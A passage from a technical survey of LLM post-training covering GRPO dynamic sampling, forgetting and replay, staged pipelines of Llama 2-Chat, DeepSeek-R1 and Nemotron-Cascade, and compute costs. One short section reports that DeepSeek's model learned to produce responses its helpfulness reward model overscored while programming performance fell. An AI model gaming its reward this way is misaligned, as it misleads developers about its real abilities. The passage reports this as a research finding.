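| 90% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 92% | 13 |

Larger groups do not necessarily reduce the number of responses needed to get a usable group. At a 5% success rate, using groups of 16 instead of eight lowers the chance of a zero-signal group to 44% but doubles the responses per group. A usable group then takes about 29 responses on average, compared with 24 for groups of eight.

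Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) counted the groups with both correct and wrong answers over the first 200 steps of GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt. These mixed groups made up about 34% of the batch for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 44% to 49% for larger ones. Filling a batch with only mixed groups would therefore take two to three times as many prompts. Most of the small model's remaining groups had only wrong answers, and the share of groups with only correct answers grew with model size.

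*Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports a larger overhead, with up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. Part of this came from discarding usable groups once the batch was full. The team instead saved these groups for the next batch, although the model had changed slightly by then. Correcting for that change made little difference.

In the *DAPO* experiments, dynamic sampling raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. It was added after several other changes, so the eight-point gain is relative to a system that already had them, not to plain GRPO. The developers also report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and the extra responses added little time to each one. In their system, every batch already has to wait for its longest response, so generation time grows less than in proportion to the number of responses.

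### What changes when zero-signal groups leave the batch

Zero-signal groups already add nothing to GRPO's reward gradient, so it is not obvious why removing them should help. If 87 of 256 groups are mixed, as in the 34% case above, averaging over all 256 gives a gradient about a third as large as averaging over the 87, with the same direction and signal-to-noise ratio. Dropping zero-signal groups without replacing them therefore acts much like raising the learning rate, and an optimiser such as Adam cancels much of the difference because it rescales each update.

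Refilling the batch from 87 mixed groups to 256 reduces the relative noise by about 40%. But plain GRPO on a batch three times as large would give the same gradient, apart from its scale. Comparing the methods step by step favors dynamic sampling because each of its steps uses more rollouts.

The other effects depend on the loss. Some programs divide advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch. Zero advantages shrink that standard deviation and so enlarge the remaining advantages, which partly offsets the smaller average. If the loss includes a KL penalty, a zero-signal group still pulls the model towards the reference on that prompt, and dropping the group removes the pull. *DAPO* has no KL penalty, so dropping groups doesn't have this effect there.

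*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tested excluding zero-signal groups, whose prompts provide no reward gradient, from the KL and entropy terms when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On hard problems, these terms otherwise keep acting on such groups, and the entropy term can push the model towards random text. Excluding the groups made training less unstable, but entropy still exploded when the model occasionally found a correct answer.

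Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of dropping groups without replacing them, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, fitted S-shaped curves to its pass rate as compute increased, and compared where the curves plateaued. Dropping zero-signal groups from the loss raised the plateau. One possible reason is that averaging over the whole batch, including these groups, shrinks the gradient as the model masters more prompts, which has an effect like lowering the learning rate. The plateau is an extrapolation, though such curves predicted longer runs well in the same study.

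Evidence for refilling is mixed. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 70.6% with GRPO plus replacement of zero-signal groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling hindered accuracy after about step 75. This is weak evidence against DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops the whole group, because the filter the paper describes can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and keep the wrong ones.

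### Whether the filter neglects hard prompts

Using small groups of a fixed size biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to dynamic sampling, but plain GRPO has it too. At a 5% success rate, dynamic sampling discards two-thirds of a prompt's groups, but these groups would contribute nothing in plain GRPO either. Refilling the batch increases the contribution of every kind of prompt by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between them. *Reinforce-Ada* addresses the bias by drawing more samples for harder prompts.

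Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a subtler criticism. They prove that, among the groups that survive the filter, the average advantage of a wrong response is larger than before by a factor of

$$\alpha^-=\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}},$$

while the factor for a correct response is $1/(1-p^{G-1})$. With groups of eight and a 10% success rate, the factors are 1.92 and 1.00. They conclude that the filter teaches the model to avoid wrong answers when it should be learning from the rare correct ones.

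The proof is correct, but the factor comes from averaging. At a 10% success rate, 48% of wrong responses are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Leaving those zeros out of the average nearly doubles it. Every response in a surviving group has the same advantage as it would under GRPO.

Gan and colleagues' remedy still improved scores. It doubles the advantage of correct responses in groups where fewer than half are correct. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.68 with GRPO, 34.55 with DAPO and 39.63 with the remedy added to DAPO. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the averages were 37.74, 41.49 and 46.89. The gain probably comes from giving rare successes more weight rather than from repairing the filter. It may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared different multipliers on the same seven benchmarks and reported each method's best checkpoint.

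*ReNCE* (2026) also found that focusing on harder problems helped. Its method did better when it kept only prompts on which at least half the rollouts were wrong than when it dropped only zero-signal groups, so the usual filter may keep too many easy prompts.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that dynamic sampling also has to generate a group's responses before discarding the group as useless. *Prompt replay* (2026) avoids some of this waste by storing prompts that recently gave a strong signal and having the current model answer them again. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first but eventually levelled off at about the same value. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead raises the sampling temperature on prompts that have stopped giving a signal, which makes a mixture of right and wrong answers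 more likely. Outside demonstrations can still be used for prompts that the model never solves.

### Whether mastered skills fade

Once a model answers a prompt correctly every time, GRPO stops reinforcing those answers, with or without a filter, and updates from other prompts can make the model fail again. Dynamic sampling provides some protection because it keeps testing the prompt as long as the prompt stays in the pool. If the model then gives both correct and incorrect answers, that group enters the update.

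Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that accepts images. During GRPO, accuracy on validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of previously solved problems that the model now got wrong kept rising. When they retested training prompts on which every rollout had been correct, at least one rollout was wrong in 269 of 1,275 retests (21%).

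That figure alone doesn't prove forgetting, because a model with a constant success rate of 97% would fail at least once in eight attempts 22% of the time. Qin and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a controlled comparison. Starting from the same checkpoint, they retrained on mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the delayed run fell behind the immediate one in the share of these prompts it still answered perfectly.

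The proposed remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of prompts the model has mastered. Every fifth step, prompts from the queue make up at most a tenth of the batch, and the current model writes new responses to them. A prompt leaves the queue if all the responses are correct and goes to the back if any are wrong. These reviews made up about 2% of training prompts and required no extra rollouts. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.25 to 64.06 with GRPO and from 61.02 to 64.46 with DAPO. Raising the share of reviews to 4% or 10% brought no further gain.

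These gains are surprisingly large. If only about a fifth of reviewed prompts produce a mixed group, roughly 0.4% of all training prompts account for the whole improvement. Other teams would need to repeat the result before a developer could count on gains this large.

Permanently removing easy prompts is riskier than skipping them for one update, because training can no longer detect whether the model has started failing them. *ReNCE* removes prompts once more than 80% of rollouts succeed, and Khatri and colleagues remove those with a pass rate of at least 90%. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, this raised the performance ceiling on validation problems drawn at random from the same dataset, so any losses on easy problems must have been smaller than the gains elsewhere, at least in mathematics.

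A more extreme selection did hurt performance. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard mathematics problems. The model became more likely to solve problems that had been beyond it at least once in many attempts, but it gradually forgot how to solve easy ones, and prolonged training lowered its average accuracy.

The same risk applies to instruction-following prompts that a developer adds to a mathematics run. While every rollout on those prompts complies, dynamic sampling replaces their groups with groups from prompts that still give mixed results, mostly mathematics. This also removes any KL penalty on the instruction prompts, so nothing in the reinforcement loss preserves the behaviour until it starts to fail, whereas a supervised replay loss applies throughout.

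## Alternating rejection sampling and policy gradients in released models

Developers of released models usually combine these methods in stages. They may filter a model's samples, train on the remaining ones with the SFT loss, train further with a policy gradient, and then sample again from the new model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish little about how they order such stages, so most details come from developers who release their models' weights. Even these developers often describe only one run of each stage, so we learn more about what they chose than about how much each choice helped.

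### Llama 2-Chat: five rounds, with PPO at the end

Meta's Llama 2-Chat, from 2023, is an early example. Meta began with SFT and stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers checked 180 examples and found that the SFT model's responses were often as good as the human-written ones, so they moved most of the annotators' effort to comparing pairs of responses. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on more than a million comparisons.

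Meta then trained five successive versions of the model. In each round of rejection sampling, the latest model generated responses to each prompt and the best available reward model picked one. Meta used only this method through version 4. After that, it also ran PPO on the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. Rejection sampling drew many responses per prompt from a fixed model, whereas PPO drew one per prompt from the model as updated in the previous step.

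A reward model becomes less accurate when the language model starts to write in ways that the reward model's training comparisons did not cover. To keep its reward models accurate, Meta collected new comparisons every week, using responses from the latest versions of the language model.

Rejection sampling also caused some forgetting. Up to version 3, each version learned only from samples of the one before, and version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. In later rounds Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions, a form of replay. Meta reports that this improved performance considerably but gives no figures. It had found the problem by reading responses rather than through a benchmark. The fix also depends on the reward model, because an old poem returns to the training set only if it scores well.

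Training the model on its own samples did not fully protect it here, perhaps because each round's samples came from a fixed checkpoint and the effects of repeated selection added up.

Meta used rejection sampling only with its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The smaller versions trained on that model's responses, which were off-policy data for them. Meta left the effects of this for later study. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, small models forgot a great deal when they trained on a larger Llama model's responses.

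### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, alternated the two methods more deliberately. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without any SFT beforehand. They rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the required format. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions.

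R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to keep the reasoning and remove these faults. It took four stages, and DeepSeek called the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

1. SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" examples taught the base model to reason in a readable, conversational style (Dev1).
2. GRPO on reasoning problems improved its accuracy, with an extra reward for keeping to one language (Dev2).
3. DeepSeek sampled solutions from this model, kept the correct ones, mixed them with general supervised data, and used the mixture for SFT (Dev3).
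4. A second GRPO stage covered both reasoning problems and general requests (R1).

The cold-start examples also came from rejection sampling. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each prompt, and DeepSeek discarded those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote the rest in a clearer style, following examples prepared by human annotators, and people checked the results. The first SFT stage therefore trained the model on some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a form that users could follow.

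In the second stage, the language reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Guo and colleagues tested it on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas language mixing got steadily worse during training without it. Mathematics scores hardly changed with the reward, though coding scores fell slightly.

DeepSeek otherwise let the policy change unusually freely. It set the clip $\varepsilon$ to 10 instead of the typical 0.2, so a token with a probability of 0.01 in a good response could rise to 0.11 before clipping stopped it. For bad responses, the lower limit, $1-\varepsilon$, was negative, so it never applied. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the model's drift but did not keep it near its starting point.

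### What the second SFT stage repaired

About 600,000 of the examples in the third stage were reasoning solutions that had passed the filter. DeepSeek checked some answers with rules and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare others with a reference answer. It also rejected reasoning with mixed languages, code blocks or long paragraphs. This let DeepSeek select for readability, which the correctness reward in the previous stage had not measured.

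Another 200,000 or so examples, 22% of the total, covered skills such as writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek took some of them from the SFT data for DeepSeek-V3. The 200,000 examples supplied only about 6% of the tokens because they were much shorter than the reasoning solutions, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with 6,100 for mathematics. If the loss weights every token equally, as it often does in SFT software, they had less influence on training than their share of the examples would imply.

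Published accounts disagree about which model went through this stage. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes it as further training of the reinforced model, Dev2. But Guo and colleagues list training settings in which both SFT stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In that case, Dev3 had never gone through reinforcement learning and learned Dev2's skills only from the 600,000 solutions. Restarting from the base model, as STaR also did, discards any unwanted behaviors that reinforcement learning trained into the parameters, except those that appear in the accepted samples.

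### R1's scores at each stage

The table gives scores in percent. IFEval scores use the strict prompt-level measure, and AlpacaEval 2 scores show how often another model preferred the response to a standard alternative. C-Eval tests general knowledge in Chinese.

| Model | Latest training stage | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME 2024 | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO on the base model | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 | 92.8 |
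| Dev1 | SFT on cold-start data | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 85.7 |
| Dev2 | GRPO on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 | 91.9 |
| Dev3 | SFT on filtered and general data | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| R1 | GRPO on reasoning and general requests | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 | 91.8 |

R1-Zero started from a base model that had never gone through instruction training, so its low IFEval score doesn't show that reinforcement learning destroyed its ability to follow instructions. Dev1 was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on only a few thousand examples. It had never scored 77.9% on AIME, so it didn't forget mathematics either.

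Dev1 and Dev2 differ by one stage of reinforcement learning, as do Dev3 and R1, so these pairs give the clearest comparisons. The first reinforcement stage raised the AIME score by 15 points and left IFEval almost unchanged, so the loss that Cheng and colleagues found after similar training is not inevitable. However, the score on ArenaHard, in which another model judges responses to difficult user requests, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%, which is some sign that performance declined elsewhere.

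The second reinforcement stage raised IFEval by 5.2 points, or about 28 prompts, and AlpacaEval by 25.5 points. It mixed several rewards, so we can't tell from the scores which of them helped. Part of the gain may also reflect the kinds of answers that automatic judges favor. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that DeepSeek-V3 made using ArenaHard's judging format, and R1's ArenaHard score rose by 16.7 points in this stage. GPT-4 judged the benchmark itself, but it and DeepSeek-V3 may favor similar answers.

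The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is harder to interpret because both the starting model and the data changed. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement on AlpacaEval and a code-editing test to the general and software engineering data. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't separate the effect of this new data from that of the filtered reasoning samples. Dev3's AIME score does show that SFT on filtered samples can pass on most or all of the gains from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found the same on their mathematics task.

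Dev3 also scored 5.5 points below Dev2 on C-Eval and did worse on reading comprehension and short factual questions. The final stage, a second round of reinforcement learning, brought all three scores close to or above Dev2's. Jin and colleagues saw a similar recovery when reinforcement learning followed SFT, though their reinforcement learning, unlike DeepSeek's second stage, did not include general requests.

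R1 never regained some of R1-Zero's strengths. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on difficult science questions and 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics competition, compared with 71.5% and 78.8% for R1. R1's IFEval score also remained about 15 prompts below the 86.1% of DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant that DeepSeek built from the same base model. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's IFEval result to instruction-following data in the last SFT and reinforcement stages, which suggests that instruction following needed direct training and did not return through better reasoning alone.

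### Why the preference reward came last

The final reinforcement stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400. When DeepSeek trained the model for longer with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming competitions fell. The model had learned to produce responses that the reward model scored too highly.

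This helps explain the order of the pipeline. A program that checks answers is hard to exploit, so DeepSeek could train on reasoning for thousands of steps. It had no equally reliable check for writing, so it relied on supervised data followed by a short reinforcement run. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final response, to interfere less with how the model solved problems. The safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the response.

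Like Meta, DeepSeek used its large model's samples to train smaller ones. It fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from the third stage.

### Nemotron-Cascade: one domain at a time

In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used mathematics, code and general requests together. Moonshot also combined domains when it trained Kimi K2, and added a PTX loss to limit forgetting. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA instead trained Alibaba's 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on one domain after another, a method they call Cascade RL.

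They trained on each domain in a separate stage mainly because some responses take longer to check than others. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but testing code requires running it, and a reward model has to process a whole response. If one batch contains all three kinds of prompt, those that are quick to check may have to wait for the slower ones. Separate stages also let the developer choose a suitable response length and learning rate for each domain.

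The model trained on supervised data only before reinforcement learning. The first SFT stage used responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The second used longer reasoning and added tool use and software engineering. It also repeated the general-domain data, which provided some replay. The reinforcement learning stages used GRPO with one update per set of rollouts, no KL penalty, and no supervised loss.

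Wang and colleagues give several reasons to expect little forgetting when a model is trained on domains in sequence, even though prompts for the first skill disappear when the next stage begins. The model generates its own training data, so old behaviours keep appearing if they still earn rewards. Reinforcement learning also doesn't require the model to match a particular text. Finally, they think the rewards in different domains are mostly compatible, because all of them are higher for accurate and useful responses.

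The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because during a mathematics stage the model samples old behaviours only on mathematics prompts. Wang and colleagues also kept the prompts in different stages as distinct as possible, for example by removing mathematics and programming from the preference stage. This avoids direct conflicts between rewards, but it also removes prompts on which the loss of an old behaviour might have been detected and corrected in a later stage.

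The final scores were nonetheless good. The table compares the models after SFT with the same models after all five reinforcement stages.

| Benchmark | 8B after SFT | 8B final | 14B after SFT | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 70.8 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| IFBench | 21.2 | 40.8 | 24.3 | 41.7 |
| ArenaHard | 70.0 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 89.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 71.1 | 63.1 | 74.6 |
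| MMLU | 83.0 | 83.7 | 84.9 | 85.1 |

No score in the table fell. The instruction-following gains came with direct training on instructions in the second reinforcement stage, and the three specialised stages that followed did not erase them. These end points can't show whether a score peaked after its own stage and then fell. Wang and colleagues also evaluated the models after every stage and report that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores and sometimes raised them.

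The smaller model scored higher on IFEval because it could answer with or without long reasoning, and its final IFEval and IFBench scores come from whichever mode did better. The 14B model always reasoned first. Its IFEval score of 81.9% is below the 85.4% of the assistant Alibaba built from the same base model, which fits the earlier evidence that long reasoning makes simple constraints harder to follow.

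### Nemotron-Cascade 2: a different order

Three months later, NVIDIA released a 30-billion-parameter successor that uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the order of the stages and no longer trained every domain separately.

| Stage after SFT | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human preferences | Instruction-following |
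| 2 | Instruction-following | Science questions, tool use and structured output |
| 3 | Mathematics | On-policy distillation |
| 4 | Competitive programming | Human preferences |
| 5 | Software engineering | Long documents |
| 6 | – | Competitive programming |
| 7 | – | Software engineering |

The first model started with preference training because it made responses less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit. The second model was trained on instruction-following first because this training lowered its ArenaHard score, whereas later preference training had little effect on its instruction-following.

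Suppose, for example, that training on skill A lowers the score on skill B by five points, and training on B lowers the score on A by one. If A comes first, the later stage can recover B's five points, and only A's single point is lost. In the reverse order, the model finishes five points down on B. A developer can use this rule only after measuring the losses, and the six reinforcement stages of Nemotron-Cascade 2 could run in 720 orders. Yang and colleagues expect the best order to change with the model, its SFT data and its training tasks, and they don't claim to have found a universal one.

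In NVIDIA's preference stage, training both with and without long reasoning converged faster and slightly improved some benchmarks, but it damaged instruction-following so badly that the model could not fully recover. NVIDIA therefore trained only with reasoning switched on. The stage lasted about 30 steps and was the only one for which Yang and colleagues report a KL penalty. They gave it a weight of 0.03 and included it to protect other skills. The claim that preference training hardly affects instruction-following applies to training under these conditions.

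The later stages seem to have preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. Yang and colleagues report 83.1% on IFBench for the instruction stage and 82.9% for the final model. The model had some help retaining this ability, since the second stage included some training on structured output and the third used an instruction-trained checkpoint as a teacher.

### Distillation to recover lost skills

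NVIDIA was more cautious about forgetting in its second report than in its first. The first emphasised how well sequential reinforcement learning resists forgetting. In the second, Yang and colleagues still find that a careful order helps, but scores on different benchmarks swung noticeably as they added training tasks. For example, some training on verifiable rewards made the model's reasoning shorter and less varied, which could hurt its performance in mathematics.

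They repaired these losses with on-policy distillation, using three earlier checkpoints as teachers. The mathematics teacher was the SFT model before any reinforcement learning. The teacher for instructions, science and tool use was a checkpoint from the first two reinforcement learning stages. The preference teacher came from a separate run that applied preference training directly to the SFT model. All three shared the student's vocabulary and starting point.

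In a mathematics-only experiment, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps and brought the student to its teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. One percentage point on the AIME is less than a third of a problem, though averaging over many attempts reduces the noise.

The results were clearer on ArenaHard, where 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5% to 85.5% on hard prompts and from 40.6% to 71.0% on creative writing. Preference training from the same checkpoint reached 80.7% and 71.2% after 160 steps. But this comparison doesn't count the preference training steps the teacher had already gone through. Distillation is therefore a fast way to transfer or recover a skill that some checkpoint already has, but it is less clear that it is a more efficient way to learn the skill in the first place.

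Four more reinforcement stages follow this distillation stage, with no second round of distillation to correct any damage they do. NVIDIA kept at least some of these stages short, at about 30 steps each for preferences and long documents. This may have limited the damage, and the final IFBench score suggests that it did for instruction-following.

### Filters inside the later stages

NVIDIA also filtered groups and prompts within these stages. It used dynamic sampling for instruction-following. For competitive programming, it removed every problem that GPT-OSS-120B had solved in all eight attempts, which left about 3,500 difficult problems.

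In one software engineering stage, a model gave each proposed repair a graded score, which served as the reward. Yang and colleagues found that very hard prompts made this training less stable, so they ignored any prompt on which no response scored above 0.5. GRPO's normalisation may explain the instability. Suppose 15 of 16 repairs score 0.1 and the other scores 0.2. The higher-scoring repair gets an advantage of about +3.9, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Without a threshold, training would strongly reinforce a poor repair that was only slightly better than the rest.

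Another stage ran the software's tests and gave a reward only when a repair worked. Before training, NVIDIA made 16 attempts at each task, removed the tasks on which all attempts succeeded, and discarded 90% of those on which all failed. There was good reason to keep the rest, because training used 64 rollouts per task, and many tasks with no success in 16 attempts can still provide a signal with that many. For example, if the model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, there is a 72% chance that all 16 attempts fail, but a 73% chance that a group of 64 contains at least one success.

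### Whether to train domains in sequence or together

NVIDIA's results on training several domains in one stage are mixed. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, training on science questions, tool use and structured output together improved all three areas without lowering other scores. These tasks had similar response lengths and checking times, so little time was wasted. But when Yang and colleagues added other domains to the long-document stage, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell. They therefore decide case by case which domains to combine.

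Competitive programming is awkward to combine with domains that produce results faster. In each training step, the model wrote responses of up to 118,000 tokens, and testing the resulting 2,048 programs then took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. If the same batch had included short instruction-following prompts, their results would have gone unused for most of that time, unless the system could update the model before all the results arrived.

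The best available comparison of complete pipelines is between Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 82.9% on IFBench against 71.5%, and 83.5% on ArenaHard against 67.7%. It did slightly worse on one tool-use benchmark, at 52.9% against 53.8%, and on translation, at 84.1 against 86.2. Yang and colleagues take the overall improvement as evidence for their sequence of stages combined with distillation. However, the two models also differed in their SFT data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order. Isolating it would require training copies of one SFT model on the same prompts with equal numbers of rollouts, one copy in sequential stages and another on all the prompts mixed together.

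## Compute, data and tuning costs

Rejection sampling uses most of its compute to generate text, and replay uses most of its compute for training, while policy gradient methods need both. We can compare them by counting arithmetic operations. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to generate a token and $6N$ to train on it, according to the estimates the Zurich team used.

### Operations for 1,000 prompts

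Suppose a developer samples eight rollouts of 2,000 tokens for each of 1,000 prompts, or 16 million tokens in all. For a model with $N$ parameters, generating them takes 32 million × $N$ operations, and a policy gradient step on all of them takes another 96 million × $N$. A replay loss on 4 million tokens adds 24 million × $N$, which increases the total by 19%. Rejection sampling that trains on one accepted response per prompt needs 12 million × $N$ for training, so with generation included it takes about a third as much compute as the policy gradient method without replay.

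| Procedure (figures in millions × $N$) | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a verifier | 32 | – | 96 | 128 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 32 | 32 | 96 | 160 |
| GRPO with 4 million replay tokens | 32 | – | 120 | 152 |
| GRPO with a 4,200-token demonstration in place of one rollout | 28 | – | 109 | 137 |
| Rejection sampling, one response kept of 8 | 32 | – | 12 | 44 |
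| Rejection sampling, one response kept of 32 | 128 | – | 12 | 140 |

Rejection sampling saves less compute the more responses the developer draws. With 32 per prompt, the number Lin and colleagues used, it takes more compute than GRPO with eight. Hard problems can take even more because they need more attempts. Setlur and colleagues, who sampled until they had one correct solution to each problem, count $2N$ operations for every token of every attempt. At 2,000 tokens per attempt, a problem that needs 512 attempts takes 16 times as much compute as one GRPO step on the same problem. However, the developer does this sampling only once, and Setlur and colleagues' batch size and number of steps imply that each solution supplied the opening for roughly 38 training prompts.

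A KL penalty requires the reference model to score every rollout, which adds $2N$ per token if the two models are the same size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts $10N$ per rollout token with a reference model and $8N$ without. Some systems also run the policy over the rollouts again to recompute their probabilities, which brings the total to $12N$. *sGPO* (2026) also estimates $12N$ per token for training, compared with $2N$ for sampling from the model beforehand to find suitable prompts.

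A reward model of the policy's size adds another $2N$ per token, and training a value model of that size for PPO adds about $8N$. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this compute by using six-billion-parameter reward and value models, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. A verifier can require almost no compute. In the first reinforcement stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that trained models to reason in Cantonese, computing the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. At the other extreme, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to score training responses and did not include the judge in its compute estimates.

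The 19% for replay is also only an example. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages per rollout. If each filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the same ratio here would add more than 780 million × $N$, six times the compute of the GRPO step itself. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this estimate. Training the largest InstructGPT model with replay took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day), and replay accounts for about 51 of them under the same assumption about passage length. The whole run used less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

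Demonstrations usually add much less. The Zurich study discussed earlier, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026), estimates that training on the demonstration accounts for about 17% of the operations in one mixed method, LUFFY, and that SFT updates account for about 2% in another, ReLIFT. Nearly all the remaining operations are for rollouts.

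### Why generation takes longer than its operations suggest

In the example, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in a GRPO step, but it takes a much larger share of the time in published measurements. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65% to 72% of each step, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 64% on average for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. If generation takes 65% of the time and training takes the rest, each operation takes five to six times as long in generation as in training.

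Generating responses is slow mainly because a model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU must load the model's weights and its stored record of the text so far. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed. In training, the whole response already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens together and make much better use of each load.

Speculative decoding exploits this difference. A drafter that uses little compute predicts several tokens, and the policy checks them in one pass. In the experiments that measured the 65% to 72% share, this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, with no visible change in accuracy during training. The whole step became only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other stages took as long as before.

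Waiting for the slowest responses adds to the delay. In one step with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *EfficientRollout* found that half the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a case in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With limits of 32,000 or more, it took over 95%.

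Generation takes a smaller share of the time in some systems. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured 49% for Qwen3-32B on prompts and responses with lengths taken from real user traffic, and 58% when the responses were longer. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 23% of the time and training took 41%, for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about three billion parameters per token. In the second stage, which involved longer reasoning, generation rose to 87%.

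Generation can also account for most of the operations in training. *Divergent Paths* (2026) attributes 89% of operations to it when training an agent based on Qwen3-8B. That figure counts every token the agent read or wrote, about 24 for each token used in training.

The techniques compare differently in elapsed time than in operations. Suppose again that generation takes 65% of the time of a plain GRPO step. The replay loss then adds about 9% to the time, compared with 19% to the operations, because it involves no generation. Rejection sampling with eight responses saves two-thirds of the operations but only 31% of the time, because it still has to generate all eight. With 32 responses, it would take more than twice as long as GRPO with eight, though generating larger batches usually uses the hardware more efficiently, which would narrow the gap.

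InstructGPT shows the same effect. By the estimate above, replay multiplied the number of operations by almost seven, but OpenAI reported that training took only twice as long.

### Obtaining demonstrations and replay data

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote and ranked responses for InstructGPT. The SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts and the reward-model set 33,000. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor rank the responses to most prompts, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues put the combined cost of the data and training at a fraction of the cost of GPT-3.

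A stronger model can write demonstrations instead, but a larger teacher uses more compute to generate them. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the policy, generating one 2,000-token solution for each of the 1,000 prompts takes 40 million × $N$ operations, nearly a third of the GRPO step. This assumes every solution is correct. The developer can reuse the solutions in later runs, which is a large advantage over rollouts.

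Using a smaller or weaker model as the source of solutions doesn't necessarily save compute. When Setlur and colleagues trained a Qwen model on openings from Llama's solutions, sampling took more compute because Llama solved the problems less often. Llama's openings also helped Qwen less than Qwen's had helped Llama.

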